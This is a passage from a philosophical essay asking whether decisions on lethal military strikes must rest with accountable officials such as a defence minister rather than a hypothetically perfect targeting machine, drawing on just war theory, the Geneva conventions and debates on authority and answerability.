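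Dorfman and Harel can explain that reaction. They hold that a decision counts as ours only if it is open to public discussion and debate, which requires transparency and the possibility of participation and challenge. Algorithms often fail to meet these conditions adequately or at all, and Dorfman and Harel think the cause is structural rather than a passing defect of current systems.

But a defence ministry also meets the conditions badly. The file on the militia leader is secret, so no citizen can read the intelligence before the strike, help choose the target or contest the order while the leader is still in the house. If the conditions apply to each decision, the minister's strike fails them, as the machine's does. A defender would presumably say that they apply to the practice as a whole, since the public can debate the policy, parliament can question the minister, and voters can remove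 the government. But then a machine might meet them too, if it worked under published rules, a committee examined its strikes and it could be withdrawn.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that justifiability would give people what they want from transparency more fully than transparency itself does. Justifiability is an algorithm's ability to give people an understanding of why its decision is correct. A perfect machine with this ability could help a committee understand why it chose this house and this night. That would meet much of the complaint about opacity, but the citizens still would not have made the decision. Similarly, a city has not decided to close a hospital just because a consultant's report explains clearly why it should.

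Cordelli's own account of acting in someone's name would exclude the machine more directly. On her view, as Volokh sets it out, an agent acts in a principal's name only if the principal validly authorized the act, the agent does it intentionally, the authorization does not rule out the agent's reasons, and the act falls within the authorization's domain, reasonably interpreted. A machine without intentions fails the second requirement, however accurate it is. The dispute then becomes about what counts as an intention, which is a less secure basis for a rule because people may come to ascribe intentions to later machines.

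Under her requirement about reasons, a minister who orders the strike because an election is ten days away may be acting on a reason that the office excludes. If so, the strike is not in the public's name, even with every required signature. The minister's standing to decide would then depend on reasons that nobody can easily check. Cordelli responds to a related worry by arguing that an official's reasons should come from an institutional ethos rather than personal goodwill.

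### Whose strike was it?

The militia is shelling the border towns, so the attack on its leader is part of a war of self-defence and is one of the acts that Dorfman and Harel reserve to the state. The minister works within a practice that has shared norms and is open to political direction. On their account, if the minister orders the strike, the citizens have killed the leader and four civilians. If a hired company selects and attacks the same house, the company has killed them, without the war aim that would have justified the deaths. Applying this argument to a machine instead of a company requires combining their claims about war with their claims about algorithms. That seems a natural step, but the result is open to the doubts about both sets of claims.

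The captain is harder to classify, because the captain is also a public official, trained in the same practice and subject to the same politicians. The unauthorized launch is presumably a private act because the captain followed a personal judgment when the practice required sending the file upward. If the minister had delegated the decision, the captain's strike would have been as public as the minister's. Dorfman and Harel therefore give a reason for an official to make the decision, but very little guidance on which official. Someone drafting a rule that names the minister will need a further argument about rank.

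Their account is also oddly limited to wars fought for a state's own interests. It leaves out wars fought for ends that do not depend on any state, with humanitarian intervention as the standard case. They suggest that anyone may fight such a war. If the militia were instead massacring villagers on its own side of the border and posed no threat to the towns, the same strike on the same man would be a rescue. The argument would then give no reason to prefer a minister to a mercenary, or apparently to a machine. Few people who want officials to decide on strikes would accept that exception.

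In *Against Privatization as Such*, Dorfman and Harel (2015) argue that privatization cuts the link between citizens and decisions and so erodes citizens' shared responsibility. In their later book they add that citizens have reason to oppose injustice wherever it happens, and an additional reason when their own officials commit it. Volokh asks what the additional reason contributes if the first is already sufficient. One possible answer is that citizens can protest a killing by any country's army, but may also owe the bereaved something when their own state is responsible, if only a share of the compensation. However, a legislature could accept that obligation by statute for a machine's strikes, even if no minister chose the target.

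### Why the minister has to read the file

Estlund raises a different objection to Harel in a discussion of courts, which doesn't mention war but easily applies to it. Harel's earlier book *Why Law Matters* defends judicial review, the power of courts to strike down legislation. Harel holds that people who think a law violates their rights have a right to a hearing, meaning a chance to voice the grievance, receive a justification, and have someone reconsider the decision. He denies that the value of a hearing depends on courts making better decisions than legislatures. One of his reasons is that if accuracy were the point, the state could replace the judges with any expert who did the job better.

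Estlund (2015), in *Comments on Alon Harel, Why Law Matters*, replies that this leaves the content of a hearing unexplained. He compares the view to claiming that every citizen has a right to screening, medicine and hospital care, but that the right has nothing to do with health. It would be a strange coincidence if some other value required exactly the same treatment as a concern for health. A hearing similarly looks like a procedure for finding the right answer. If accuracy did not matter, a panel of court reporters could listen politely to the complaint and then read out a justification that judges had written in advance. It would also be unclear why the reconsideration should not end with a coin toss.

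Harel might say that petitioners deserve a real response to what they say. Estlund grants that this has some value for them, but notes that courts also let outsiders and judges raise arguments the petitioner never thought of. That practice makes sense if the court is trying to get the answer right.

Approval of a strike has the same features. The staff's checks and estimates make sense as ways of getting the answer right, and the minister is supposed to weigh them. Hardly anyone who wants a minister to decide would be satisfied if the minister signed without opening the file. Yet if all that mattered were that an entitled person decided, that signature would be enough, because the strike would still be just as much the minister's act and the public's.

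Dorfman and Harel can reply that deference is itself a task one can do badly, a reply Harel lacked in the case of courts. If the citizens want their state to kill the militia leader, and to spare civilians where it can, an official who does not find out whether the leader is at home has not deferred to them. The minister therefore has to deliberate to act in their name, and could not do so by tossing a coin. This is a good answer, but it makes accuracy matter again. The decision is the public's partly because it does what the public wants done, and a machine might be better at doing that.

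There is also no petitioner. Harel's hearing begins when a person comes forward with a grievance, but the people in the house don't know that the minister is reading a file about them, so they can't complain or get a reply. If the minister must look for reasons against the attack, that duty can't depend on anyone exercising a right to a hearing. The minister must have it either for the sake of accuracy or because it is owed to people who will never know about it.

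Estlund's own proposal combines procedure and accuracy, and he again models it on the jury. Many rules of a criminal trial make sense only as ways to find out whether the defendant committed the crime. Others work against accuracy, such as the exclusion of improperly obtained evidence and the high standard of proof, which predictably frees some guilty people.

Courts demand strong proof because they make mistakes and convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A perfect machine, unlike a jury, would make no mistakes, so the demand would have no purpose. The rule on improperly obtained evidence would keep some purpose, but a machine could follow it. Both rules have counterparts in strikes. Insisting on near certainty about who is in the house guards against error, so a perfect machine would make it unnecessary. A ban on using intelligence from torture has other grounds,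 but the state could bind the machine by it, so neither rule would leave anything for the minister to do.

The mixed account still requires that the decider's credentials be acceptable to every qualified view. Estlund says that this requirement respects a citizen's right to a certain "standing", and that it explains why judges should review laws even if some wiser group exists. Like his argument about democracy, it excludes the machine only while reasonable people can doubt the machine. Estlund accepts this dependence on the facts. He writes that many people would keep judicial review without good reason to think it improves decisions, "but I am not one of them". A drafter who agreed with him would reserve strikes to officials for now and provide for revisiting the question. Harel wanted a justification that did not depend on such evidence, but he seems unable to have one that also requires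 the minister to read the file.

Valentini takes a narrower position between them in *On the Value of Constitutions and Judicial Review*, agreeing with Harel that a hearing can have value apart from its results, but only where people disagree about justice in particular ways. Even if a perfect machine established who was in the house, people would still disagree about how many townspeople an attack must save for each foreign civilian it kills. If Valentini is right about courts, a procedure in which someone voices those views and an official responds could be worth having even when all the facts are settled. But the foreign civilians, unlike the townspeople, could not take part in it.

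### People who have no vote

The people a strike kills are usually foreigners, outside the public for which the minister speaks. In a passage that Valentini quotes, Harel says that the arguments of *Why Law Matters* "are not universal ones" and rest on how institutions have developed in western liberal traditions. The later theory is also limited to the minister's own public. Under that theory, deference makes the minister's decision the citizens' own, but the minister has not deferred to the perspective of the people in the house, who would presumably object to the strike, so the order is as one-sided toward them as a machine's would be.

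A defender could accept this and say that the state owes its own public a decision by an official with standing. The citizens will bear the retaliation and the responsibility, so the state must not commit them to a killing that nobody decided on in their name. It owes foreigners only a justified decision. This position is coherent and probably the best answer on Dorfman and Harel's terms. But it also means that a bereaved family abroad would have no complaint about a correct strike that a machine decided on alone. Only voters in the country that fired the missile could complain, and they may not feel strongly about it.

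Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, offer the foreigners more. They criticize both those who judge autonomous weapons only by results and those who would forbid them on principle even if the weapons complied with the law of war. Presenting the argument at the United Nations, Lieblich says that the second group appeals to dignity and due process without explaining why these apply in war, where states have traditionally treated enemy citizens as part of the enemy.

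Lieblich's explanation starts from a change in war. The older view was perhaps tolerable when roughly equal states fought each other and each could protect its own people. In most wars now, a powerful army fights an armed group in a weak or failing state, and civilians have no accountable government to protect them from that army. The attacker decides what happens to them and is often the only party able to protect them. Lieblich concludes that the attacker is exercising executive power over individuals, much as a government does at home, and therefore has the basic duties of administrative law.

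He relies on the principle of equal moral worth, which forbids a state from treating foreigners worse than a certain minimum, in ways it would never treat its own people. He does not claim that a state must treat foreign civilians just like its own citizens. His example is a 1995 European directive, since replaced, that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. If a state will not let software alone decide a citizen's application for credit, it is questionable whether it may let software alone decide whether a foreigner lives.

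Lieblich relies on the duty to exercise discretion and not to bind it in advance, which lawyers call fettering it. In a British case he cites, a ministry refused to pay British Oxygen grants for the company's gas cylinders because its policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25 each. The House of Lords let the policy stand, provided that the ministry remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Administrative law thus allows rules made in advance, as long as someone remains willing to consider exceptions.

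Lieblich argues that in war this openness has to last until the moment before firing. If two children arrive at the militia leader's house at nine in the evening, someone must be able to take them into account. The programmers' discretion months earlier is not enough, since they could not have considered these children. Telling the machine to stop whenever a situation becomes complicated is not enough either, because recognizing a complication already takes discretion. Lieblich extends the duty, more tentatively, to fighters. The moral case for killing them rests at least partly on the threat they pose, so the state may owe even the militia leader some thought about whether it could capture him.

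Two reasons support the duty. The first is the quality of decisions. Nobody can foresee every complicated situation, so good decisions over the long run need constant adjustment. A perfect machine, however, would count the children and adjust. The second reason is respect for the individual, which requires the executive to consider that person's own case. This reason can hold even against a perfect machine, although Lieblich's objection covers only machines that cannot reflect on their own thinking.

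But a captain can show this kind of respect as well as a minister can, and combining this argument with Dorfman and Harel's raises a more serious problem. If striking the house is a way of governing the people inside it, the decision begins to require the kind of standing that a government needs over its own citizens. The minister has no such standing over these foreigners, who, unlike British Oxygen, cannot write to the ministry to make their case. Describing war as government gives them a claim to consideration, but it also makes it clearer that the person considering them does not represent them.

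### What an order is for

Lieblich wants both the commander who plans an attack and the subordinates who carry it out to exercise discretion. In a reply to Lieblich and Benvenisti, the legal scholar Bassok objects that they misunderstand the concept of an order. His earlier paper, *Missing in Action* (2016), argued that lawyers now approve more and more military operations while soldiers lose their direct view of the battlefield, and that together these changes make soldiers more likely to carry out certain manifestly unlawful orders.

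Bassok takes the concept from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who treats an order as an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on one's own weighing of certain other reasons. The order to attack the militia leader's house is meant to spare the crew from weighing the diplomatic damage and the expected deaths again. They must still refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but in Bassok's view they can recognize one without the tests of administrative law. Bassok thinks emotion would still distinguish soldiers from machines even if lawyers had cleared every order, because a soldier can see what carrying out such an order will do and find it unbearable. If administrative discretion were the only difference, that clearance would remove it.

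His account of orders seems right about the crew, at least as a description of what armies expect. But nobody ordered the minister to strike, so the minister must do the weighing that the crew may leave out. Read this way, the reply places the duty of discretion on whoever gives the order. This gives some support for reserving the decision to a person with real discretion, though a captain with delegated authority would also qualify.

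The appeal to emotion gives weaker support for reserving the decision to a minister. Grimal and Pollard examine whether an embodied artificial intelligence should itself refuse orders that appear manifestly unlawful or immoral. A perfect machine would refuse every order that deserves refusal, whether or not it felt horror. If horror matters because it prevents wrongful killings, such a machine makes it unnecessary. If horror matters for its own sake, the decision should rest with someone who can see the target, more likely a drone operator than a minister reading a summary of the file.

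## Authority to wage war and authority to command

Writers on the ethics of war asked who may order killing on a community's behalf long before there were elected ministers. They founded just war theory, which sets conditions that a war must meet, such as a just cause and harm in proportion to the good it will do. Another condition is legitimate authority, which means that only a certain kind of person or body may wage war. If this condition also applies to single strikes, and for reasons other than the accuracy of the decisions, the minister's standing has a basis that does not depend on a theory of democracy. Armies also rely on the narrower authority of commanders over their subordinates, which has its own law and its own philosophical dispute.

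### Why authority came first

Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, lists the sovereign's authority first among three conditions for a just war, before just cause and right intention. He argues that it is "not the business of a private individual to declare war", because a private person can take a grievance to a superior's court and has no right to call up the people, which war requires. Aquinas cites Augustine, who wrote around the year 400 that the natural order leaves the decision to go to war with the ruler. Augustine also holds, in *The City of God*, that a soldier who kills on lawful orders is not guilty of murder, but one who kills on his own authority is guilty of shedding human blood. A captain who launches a weapon without authority is in much the same position.

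Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, connects the early prominence of the legitimate authority requirement with medieval politics. Many kinds of ruler held overlapping powers, and the pressing question was which of them had the right to make war. The requirement excluded private war. A baron whose neighbour had seized his land was supposed to go to their common overlord, and was not allowed to burn the neighbour's villages even if his claim to the land was right.

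Aquinas's reasons would mostly still hold if a machine never erred. Courts exist partly because people judge badly in their own cause, so a baron who never erred would need them less. But a court also settles a dispute for both sides, which neither side can do alone, even if it is right. The power to call up the people has even less to do with error, because being right about a war would not give a machine a claim on anyone's service. However, Aquinas's sovereign does not need to answer to his subjects, so the argument supports a requirement of standing, but not of democratic standing.

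### What authority is supposed to change

Parry separates two claims about authority in war. On what he calls the restrictive version, a war is wrong unless the right kind of body fights it, however good the cause. On the permissive version, people who fight for the right kind of body may do things that would otherwise be wrong. If the restrictive version applied to strikes, the captain's launch would be wrong. The permissive version might explain why a crew acting on the minister's order may kill when a private gunman may not. The permissive version mattered more to medieval writers than it does now, because they allowed private people to do much less. According to the legal scholar George Fletcher, whom Parry cites, English law had no theory that made killing in self-defence fully lawful until a statute of 1532.

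Jeff McMahan, Cécile Fabre, Helen Frowe and other philosophers whom Parry calls reductivists reject both versions. They hold that the morality of killing is the same in war as anywhere else. People who contribute to a serious unjust threat can become liable to defensive force, meaning that force against them no longer violates their rights. Killing anyone else requires a lesser-evil justification, such as saving many more lives. On this view, the militia leader is liable, the deaths of the four civilians are the lesser evil, and nothing further is needed to justify the killings. A resident of a shelled town who owned a suitable missile would therefore be permitted to launch it.

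In *Cosmopolitan War* (2012), Fabre starts from the principle that individuals matter equally whatever political community they belong to. She thinks the traditional account of who may kill in war conflicts with that principle. If people have a right to defend themselves and others, it is hard to see why they should lose it because they lack a government. She concludes, in a passage Parry quotes, that disorganized groups and even individuals "can have the right to go to war". Reductivists can still care about a belligerent's size and organization, because these affect its chance of success. But then the minister's office matters only as evidence of the ministry's competence, and a perfect machine would be more competent.

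Fabre's case is strongest where no decent state exists, for instance when a minority fights back against a government that is massacring it. Aquinas's first reason fails there too, since the victims have no court to go to. Fabre's case is weaker when the people in danger have their own view about whether anyone should fight for them. Parry's defence of the restrictive version rests on their consent.

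### Whose consent a war needs

Suppose Angela unjustly attacks Vicky, who understands her situation but refuses Rachel's help. Parry thinks it would be wrong for Rachel to defend Vicky anyway, even though Angela is liable to defensive force. There is a justification for force, but Rachel lacks the standing to act on it because the interests at stake are Vicky's. If the same holds in war, a belligerent has authority only when the people it fights for have authorized it. This requirement then comes from the ordinary morality of self-defence, which reductivists say should be the source of all the rules of war.

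Vicky may refuse even if Rachel is certain, and correct, that Vicky will be badly hurt. Similarly, the people of the border towns might prefer to endure another week of shelling while a mediator works. A perfect machine could take their refusal into account and hold fire, but the decision would still be theirs.

Groups cannot consent in the way Vicky can. One difficulty, which Parry calls the demos problem, is that a majority vote cannot determine who should have a vote. He imagines a vote on capping footballers' pay in Britain. Fans of the richest clubs would reject the cap, football fans as a whole would accept it, and the British public as a whole would reject it. In the militia case, the townspeople might vote to strike, while the rest of the country might vote against it for fear of a wider war. Giving the decision to a national minister treats the whole country as the relevant group,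 which is a substantive choice that does not follow from the idea of consent.

Benbaji (2018), in *Legitimate Authority in War*, asks in whose name, for whose benefit and at whose cost a war is fought. He argues that the people on whose behalf it is fought and those who will bear its costs, two groups that usually overlap, should have a veto, and that ignoring this requirement compromises fair political participation. In the militia case, the strike is in the country's name and mainly for the towns' benefit, while the costs fall on the country, its neighbour and the four civilians. If everyone who bore a cost had a veto, the four civilians could block the strike, and civilians could block almost any war. Anyone who defends reserving the decision to ministers therefore has to limit the veto to the state's own people and justify that limit.

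Parry raises a further problem with majorities. He imagines a case in which kidnappers are torturing ten members of a religious group, and a sniper can rescue them all. Eight refuse rescue on pacifist grounds, and two want to be saved. Parry thinks the sniper clearly may shoot, because the eight have no right to decide whether anyone defends the other two. But if one willing victim is always enough, the requirement excludes almost no wars.

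Parry suggests that war differs from the kidnapping in ways that might restore it. Wars often defend shared goods, such as territory and political independence, over which a collective decision seems appropriate. They also endanger the people they are meant to protect, and they kill bystanders, which is harder to justify when the people who would benefit reject the benefit. The strike on the militia leader shares the last two features, since the towns may suffer retaliation and the four civilians die for the towns' sake. Parry admits that the details need much more work, but the consent argument is the best modern reason for thinking that authority in war is more than a sign of competence.

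### Strikes that start wars

Philosophers usually separate the justice of going to war from the justice of conduct within it, and the restrictive requirement belongs to the first. Once a proper authority has gone to war, nobody thinks a gunner needs the sovereign's permission for each shell. If a machine chose a target during an authorized campaign, that would violate none of Aquinas's conditions.

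But some strikes are themselves decisions to risk a war. In January 2020 President Donald Trump ordered the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad airport. Iran responded within days by firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. The exchange stopped there, but the strike had put both countries at risk of war. Other strikes widen an existing war by bringing in a new state.

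The strike on the militia leader belongs partly to an existing war and might start another. The state is already fighting the militia, but the house is in a neighbouring country that may treat the missile as an attack. If the neighbour has consented to the strike or has already joined the fighting, the requirement adds nothing. Otherwise, a captain who launches on private judgment resembles the baron in exposing a population to a war it has not chosen.

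This argument gives a reason to require a certain rank, which Dorfman and Harel's theory of acting in the public's name did not. But it may set that rank too high. Constitutions often give decisions about war to a head of government or a legislature, as the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. A defence minister might have no more right than a captain to start a war with a neighbouring state, so a drafter who relies on this argument would have to name someone higher.

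The argument also allows advance authorization. A perfect machine would correctly predict whether the neighbour will retaliate, but the decision to accept that risk belongs to the public that bears it. A cabinet could make that decision on Monday by resolving to strike the leader wherever he appears, even if war results. If a machine then found him on Thursday, the proper authority would already have decided. Under the restrictive requirement, a new decision is needed only if the strike carries a risk that the cabinet has not yet accepted.

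### A person responsible for subordinates

The law requires responsible command for strikes within a war. The regulations annexed to the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare extend the rights and duties of belligerents to militias and volunteer corps that meet four conditions. The first is "to be commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates". Members must also wear a distinctive emblem recognizable at a distance, carry arms openly and follow the laws of war. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 repeats the command requirement almost word for word in defining which captured members of militias and resistance movements are prisoners of war.

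Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, extends the idea to all armed forces. Article 43 requires the forces of each party to a conflict to be "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates" and to have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war.

The word "person" in the older texts rules out a machine as sole commander, but not a machine that chooses targets. If software gave the crews their orders and no officer was above it, no person would command them, and a militia organized that way would fail the condition. In the operations centre, however, officers could still command the crews while a machine chose the target. The drafters of 1907 had no reason to consider whether such a machine would be a weapon or a subordinate, but the text does not forbid it to choose in either case. If it is a weapon,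 the commander is responsible for using it, as with artillery. If it is a subordinate, the commander is responsible for its conduct, but commanders leave many decisions to subordinates.

Under the Hague and Geneva texts, one condition for counting as a lawful fighter is being commanded by a person responsible for subordinates. The texts do not specify that person's rank, and a lieutenant can qualify. An army does not fail the condition when one captain launches a strike without permission, because the captain still has superiors who can order a court martial.

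One purpose of responsible command is to make fighters obey the law, and a machine that always obeyed the law would need no officer for that. Article 43 also requires the command to be responsible to the state or other party it fights for, which is closer to the question of standing. A machine's accuracy cannot meet that requirement. But a commander who had to answer to the state for putting the machine into service might meet it without approving each strike.

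### Those who plan or decide

Article 57 of the same treaty deals more directly with individual strikes. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods so as to limit harm to civilians, and to refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A further clause requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but it does not specify who must call the attack off.

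The article does not specify a rank, so a captain who decides on an attack has the same duties as a minister who does. National rules determine whether the captain was entitled to decide. When Switzerland ratified the treaty in 1982, it entered a reservation that limited these duties to commanders at battalion level and above, but it later withdrew the reservation.

"Those" presumably means people. It would be absurd if nobody had the duties whenever a machine selected the target, so they most naturally fall on whoever decided to use the machine. That person is responsible for the precautions but need not examine each target. How much one decision can cover depends on how large a single attack can be. If a night's operation against all the militia's rocket launchers counts as one attack, a commander could decide on it once and let the machine find the launchers. The treaty defines attacks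 as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, which does not settle how large one attack can be.

The duty to verify may even be a reason against reserving the decision to an official. If a ministry owns a machine that never misidentifies anyone, consulting it is feasible. A minister who ignored its finding that the leader had left the house could hardly claim to have done everything feasible. The duties in Article 57 all concern getting the attack right, and a perfect machine would make them easier to meet, except where reasonable people disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive. Neither the article nor the rule of responsible command provides an argument that an accurate attack is wrong because the wrong person chose it.

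### A mistaken order from a fair process

The moral question about command is why a subordinate should act on a superior's judgment when that judgment is wrong. Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), gives the example of Jason, a jailer. A court has sentenced a man to 20 years for embezzling $1,000. Jason sees that anything over five years is indefensible, and he could easily let the man escape after five. Estlund thinks Jason is permitted, and even obliged, to keep him locked up because the sentence came from a responsible trial. He argues that the same holds when an honest jury convicts an innocent man, although he allows that there might be a narrow exception for a jailer who saw the crime.

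Estlund argues that a soldier in an unjust war is in Jason's position. The state wrongs the people it attacks, but the soldier who obeys does not act wrongly, provided that the order came from a process honestly aimed at fighting only just wars. Estlund calls this the honest mistake standard. It requires legally legitimate procedures and robust public deliberation, with a publicly evident tendency to go to war only when war is just. Official deception or severe limits on debate would count against a state, and Nazi Germany plainly failed the standard. Estlund says that if the American political system met the standard when the US invaded Iraq in 2003, even a soldier who correctly believed that Iraq was no serious threat had to obey, as long as the government's contrary view was not too unreasonable.

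Estlund also applies the idea to particular attacks. He says authority has a "range of error". An order does not bind if it is not even close to what would be just given the facts as the authority states them, or if that view of the facts is not even close to reasonable. A soldier might therefore be obliged to attack a civilian whom the authorities mistakenly, but not too unreasonably, believe to be a combatant. By the same reasoning, the minister who trusted a bad informant could still bind the crew to attack the militia leader's house, even if the crew suspected the leader had gone.

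This argument depends partly on accuracy. Estlund imagines citizens voting on whom to jail according to whom they would like to see there. The procedure is fair because everyone, including the accused, has one vote, but no part of it is designed to find out who is guilty, and Estlund doubts that it could justify jailing anyone. He finds a similar concern in the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who wrote in 1539 that a king who decides on war alone will make mistakes and should rely on the opinion of the many and the wise. Vitoria seems to have thought that such deliberation would usually leave subjects with no reason to doubt the war. Estlund considers that far too optimistic, so he needs an authority that can bind a soldier who still has good reason to think the order mistaken. On his account, the process must tend to be right, but its decision need not be the best evidence the soldier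 has.

### Victims outside the process

Renzo (2013), in *Democratic authority and the duty to fight unjust wars*, criticized Estlund's account, and Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, restates a difficulty with the jailer example. A convict is subject to the court's authority. If a duty to obey the law includes a duty to accept mistaken verdicts, that authority obliges the convict to accept imprisonment as well as obliging Jason to hold him. Foreigners whom a state attacks by mistake have no such duty, because they were never subject to its authority. The four civilians in the militia leader's house are in that position, so although the minister's authority may explain why the crew should obey, it cannot explain why the civilians should accept being harmed.

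*Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (Renzo, 2018) argues that an order given in good faith by a legitimate state creates a real duty to fight, even in an unjust war, but that a stronger duty not to kill innocent people can override it. In Renzo's view, soldiers may not reweigh every order, since that would defeat the point of having an authority. They must start to weigh the innocent lives for themselves once they have good grounds to believe that the order is a mistake and are confident enough in that belief. He compares the order to a promise to turn on a friend's garden sprinklers, which is binding but must be broken if the person who made it discovers that the switch will electrocute a neighbour. Venezia and Sánchez Brígido (2023), in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism*, reject Renzo's account, partly because they think it does not adequately separate seriously wrong orders that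 bind from those that do not.

Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, largely defends Renzo's theory against reductivists but does not answer the objection about foreigners. He also asks why the theory gives a soldier's confidence so much more weight than the gravity of the wrong. He suggests that a soldier need not be especially confident before refusing to obey if obeying would help bring about the collapse of civilization. Renzo replies that soldiers with equally tentative doubts might also refuse to fight a war needed to prevent that collapse.

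Estlund's main argument is more useful to someone who wants to reserve lethal decisions to ministers. He imagines that Crushia invades Nukraine with a million soldiers, most of them forced to fight. Together they kill or severely injure about 450,000 people, so the average invader has at most a 0.45 chance of doing such harm. Each is also an imminent threat for only a tiny fraction of the time. If only preventing death and injury could justify killing these soldiers, Nukraine would effectively have to surrender, which many people find hard to believe. Estlund then imagines a vigilante who wants to kill the same invaders to defend Nukraine's independence, but has no orders to do so. He suggests that it may be wrong for the vigilante to kill them, even though Nukraine's soldiers are permitted to, because the society should decide whether to defend itself by force.

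The vigilante is a clearer case than the captain, since the cause is just and the targets are the same. Renzo agrees that the society should decide, but denies that this gives orders any power to justify killing. Authorization may be a necessary condition for fighting, he says, just as being eighteen is a legal condition for drinking in many countries but gives nobody a reason to drink. This is a good reply to Estlund, but it doesn't undermine the minister's position, because a rule that reserves strikes needs authorization only as a condition, and the facts about the militia can be the reason to attack. Renzo does challenge the assumption that the right belongs to officials. He assigns it to the political community, which can keep it even under foreign occupation, when it has no institutions able to issue orders.

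### When the crew has a perfect machine

The permissive version of authority depends much more on accuracy. Parry defends it with Joseph Raz's service conception, on which an authority is legitimate when people act better by obeying it than by following their own judgment. Decisions about war sometimes require serious harm, and some people judge them better than others. A soldier may therefore do best to follow a policy of obeying a better judge, even though some orders will be mistaken. Suppose a soldier would judge 80 of 100 proposed strikes correctly and the ministry would judge 90 correctly. Obedience cuts the soldier's errors from 20 to 10. The soldier would have been right in some of those 10 cases, but cannot pick them out without relying on their own judgment again and losing the benefit of the policy.

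If the soldier had a machine that everyone knew was perfect, obeying the ministry when the two disagreed would produce ten errors that the soldier could have avoided. Parry holds that an order does not bind a soldier who can see, without repeating the authority's reasoning, that it is mistaken, and the machine would let the soldier see every mistake this way. The soldier would also meet Renzo's threshold of justified confidence, so the lives of the innocent would normally outweigh the order.

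The range of error that Estlund allows would also shrink. A minister may reasonably believe an informant who says the leader is at home, but not when a machine known never to err reports that the leader left in the afternoon. On Estlund's argument, which was meant to explain why mistaken orders can bind, the crew would then have no duty to obey mistaken orders of this kind. This would be true even if the machine had no authority of its own, because the crew would need it only as evidence.

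The argument from coordination holds up somewhat better, since an army whose members act separately can fail even if they all judge well. The philosopher Victor Tadros argues that a machine could solve such problems by issuing arbitrary instructions that everyone had agreed to follow. Renzo answers that people who have such an agreement have already solved the problem, and that authorities are needed where there is no agreement. Someone would therefore have to make the army follow the machine, but a government could do that once, by adopting it, without approving every strike.

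In *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*, Christiano (2025) gives a reason to obey that does not depend on results. Suppose a majority thinks a probable future attack justifies striking first, while a minority would wait until the attack was nearly certain. If the majority wins after an open debate, members of the minority who refuse to go along may be failing to treat their fellow citizens as equals. A perfect forecast of the attack would not settle the disagreement, because the two groups differ about how much risk justifies a war. But the people under attack took no part in the debate, so Christiano concludes that the soldier faces a dilemma. Renzo thinks there is no dilemma once the soldier is confident that the war is unjust, because fellow citizens could not reasonably complain if the soldier refused to fight.

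In the 2025 article, Estlund no longer relies on the accuracy of democratic procedures. He thinks it reasonable to hold that a jailer may not act as judge and jury, even when all the evidence, including the verdict itself, points to the prisoner's innocence. This is close to a pure argument from standing. But he defends obedience only when the state has done all that anyone could expect to avoid fighting unjustly and has considered any relevant evidence the soldier has. A ministry that ignored a perfect machine would fail those conditions. Its orders would still bind the crew mainly when the machine had found no mistake, for example when attacking tonight and waiting a week were equally defensible. If the minister then ordered the crew to wait, the captain could not cite the machine as a reason to launch.

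## Answering for the death

Suppose the minister orders the strike on the militia leader, and the sister of one of the four dead civilians writes to the ministry to ask why her brother died. A press officer replies with an accurate account of the shelling, the intelligence and the estimate of civilian deaths. The letter explains the death, but the press officer cannot answer for it because they had no part in the decision. Premise 3 of the argument from standing is that nobody can be entitled to order a killing without being answerable for it. To assess that premise, we need to know what is missing from the press officer's letter, and whether it would also be missing if a machine had chosen the target.

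### What answering involves

Answering for a death has four parts. Someone, such as a parliamentary committee, must be entitled to ask for an explanation. A particular person must have a duty to reply. That person must give their own reasons, such as "I thought the towns could not stand another week", and not just report that the file recommended an attack. Finally, the reply must be able to have consequences, such as censure of the minister, a forced resignation or a change of policy.

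Sparrow (2007) holds in *Killer Robots* that the relatives of people killed in war are "entitled to an answer as to why they died". He takes that answer to include who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. The press officer could name the minister in the letter, but could not give the minister's reasons unless the minister had supplied them.

Blame, criminal guilt and compensation often accompany answering, but each can occur without it. Blame requires wrongdoing without an excuse, and an official might give such good reasons that nobody finds fault. Criminal guilt requires an offence and proof, so an acquitted officer may still have to explain the decision to a committee. Compensation can come from someone who decided nothing, so the treasury could send the sister a cheque without anyone telling her why her brother died. The philosopher Linda Eggert argues in *Compensating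 beneficiaries* that people may be owed compensation even for permissible harm, and that the duty to pay need not fall on whoever caused it.

### Why a justified killing might need an account

The most obvious reason to demand an account of a killing is that outsiders cannot tell whether it was justified until somebody explains it. This is a good reason for oversight now, but it depends on outsiders' uncertainty. If everyone knew that a machine never erred, they would know that its strikes were justified without an explanation.

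A different reason applies even when nobody doubts that the act was right. For example, a woman takes her neighbour's van without asking because a child is bleeding and the ambulance is an hour away, and she dents it on the way to the hospital. The neighbour agrees that she should have taken it. He would still expect her to tell him in person, and would find it strange if she instead sent him an infallible judge's confirmation that she had been right.

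Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, borrow a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson that helps to explain this. A person infringes a right by acting against it, but violates it only if they ought not to have done so. The woman infringed the neighbour's right to his van, and the strike infringes the four civilians' right not to be killed, but neither act violates a right. If infringing a right leaves something owed, an explanation from the person responsible is plausibly part of what is owed, even though the strike was correct.

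This does not yet show that a person must decide on each strike. Suppose the village had installed a system that never misjudges an emergency, and the system had unlocked the van and driven the child to hospital. The neighbour might still want somebody to come to the door, but that person could probably be whoever installed the system. They could say that they had set it to borrow vehicles when a life was at stake, and that they stood by that choice.

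A demand for reasons for the particular strike is stronger when the facts support more than one choice. If attacking tonight and waiting a week for the mediator were equally defensible, the sister could ask why the state did not wait, and only someone who had a reason for choosing tonight could answer her.

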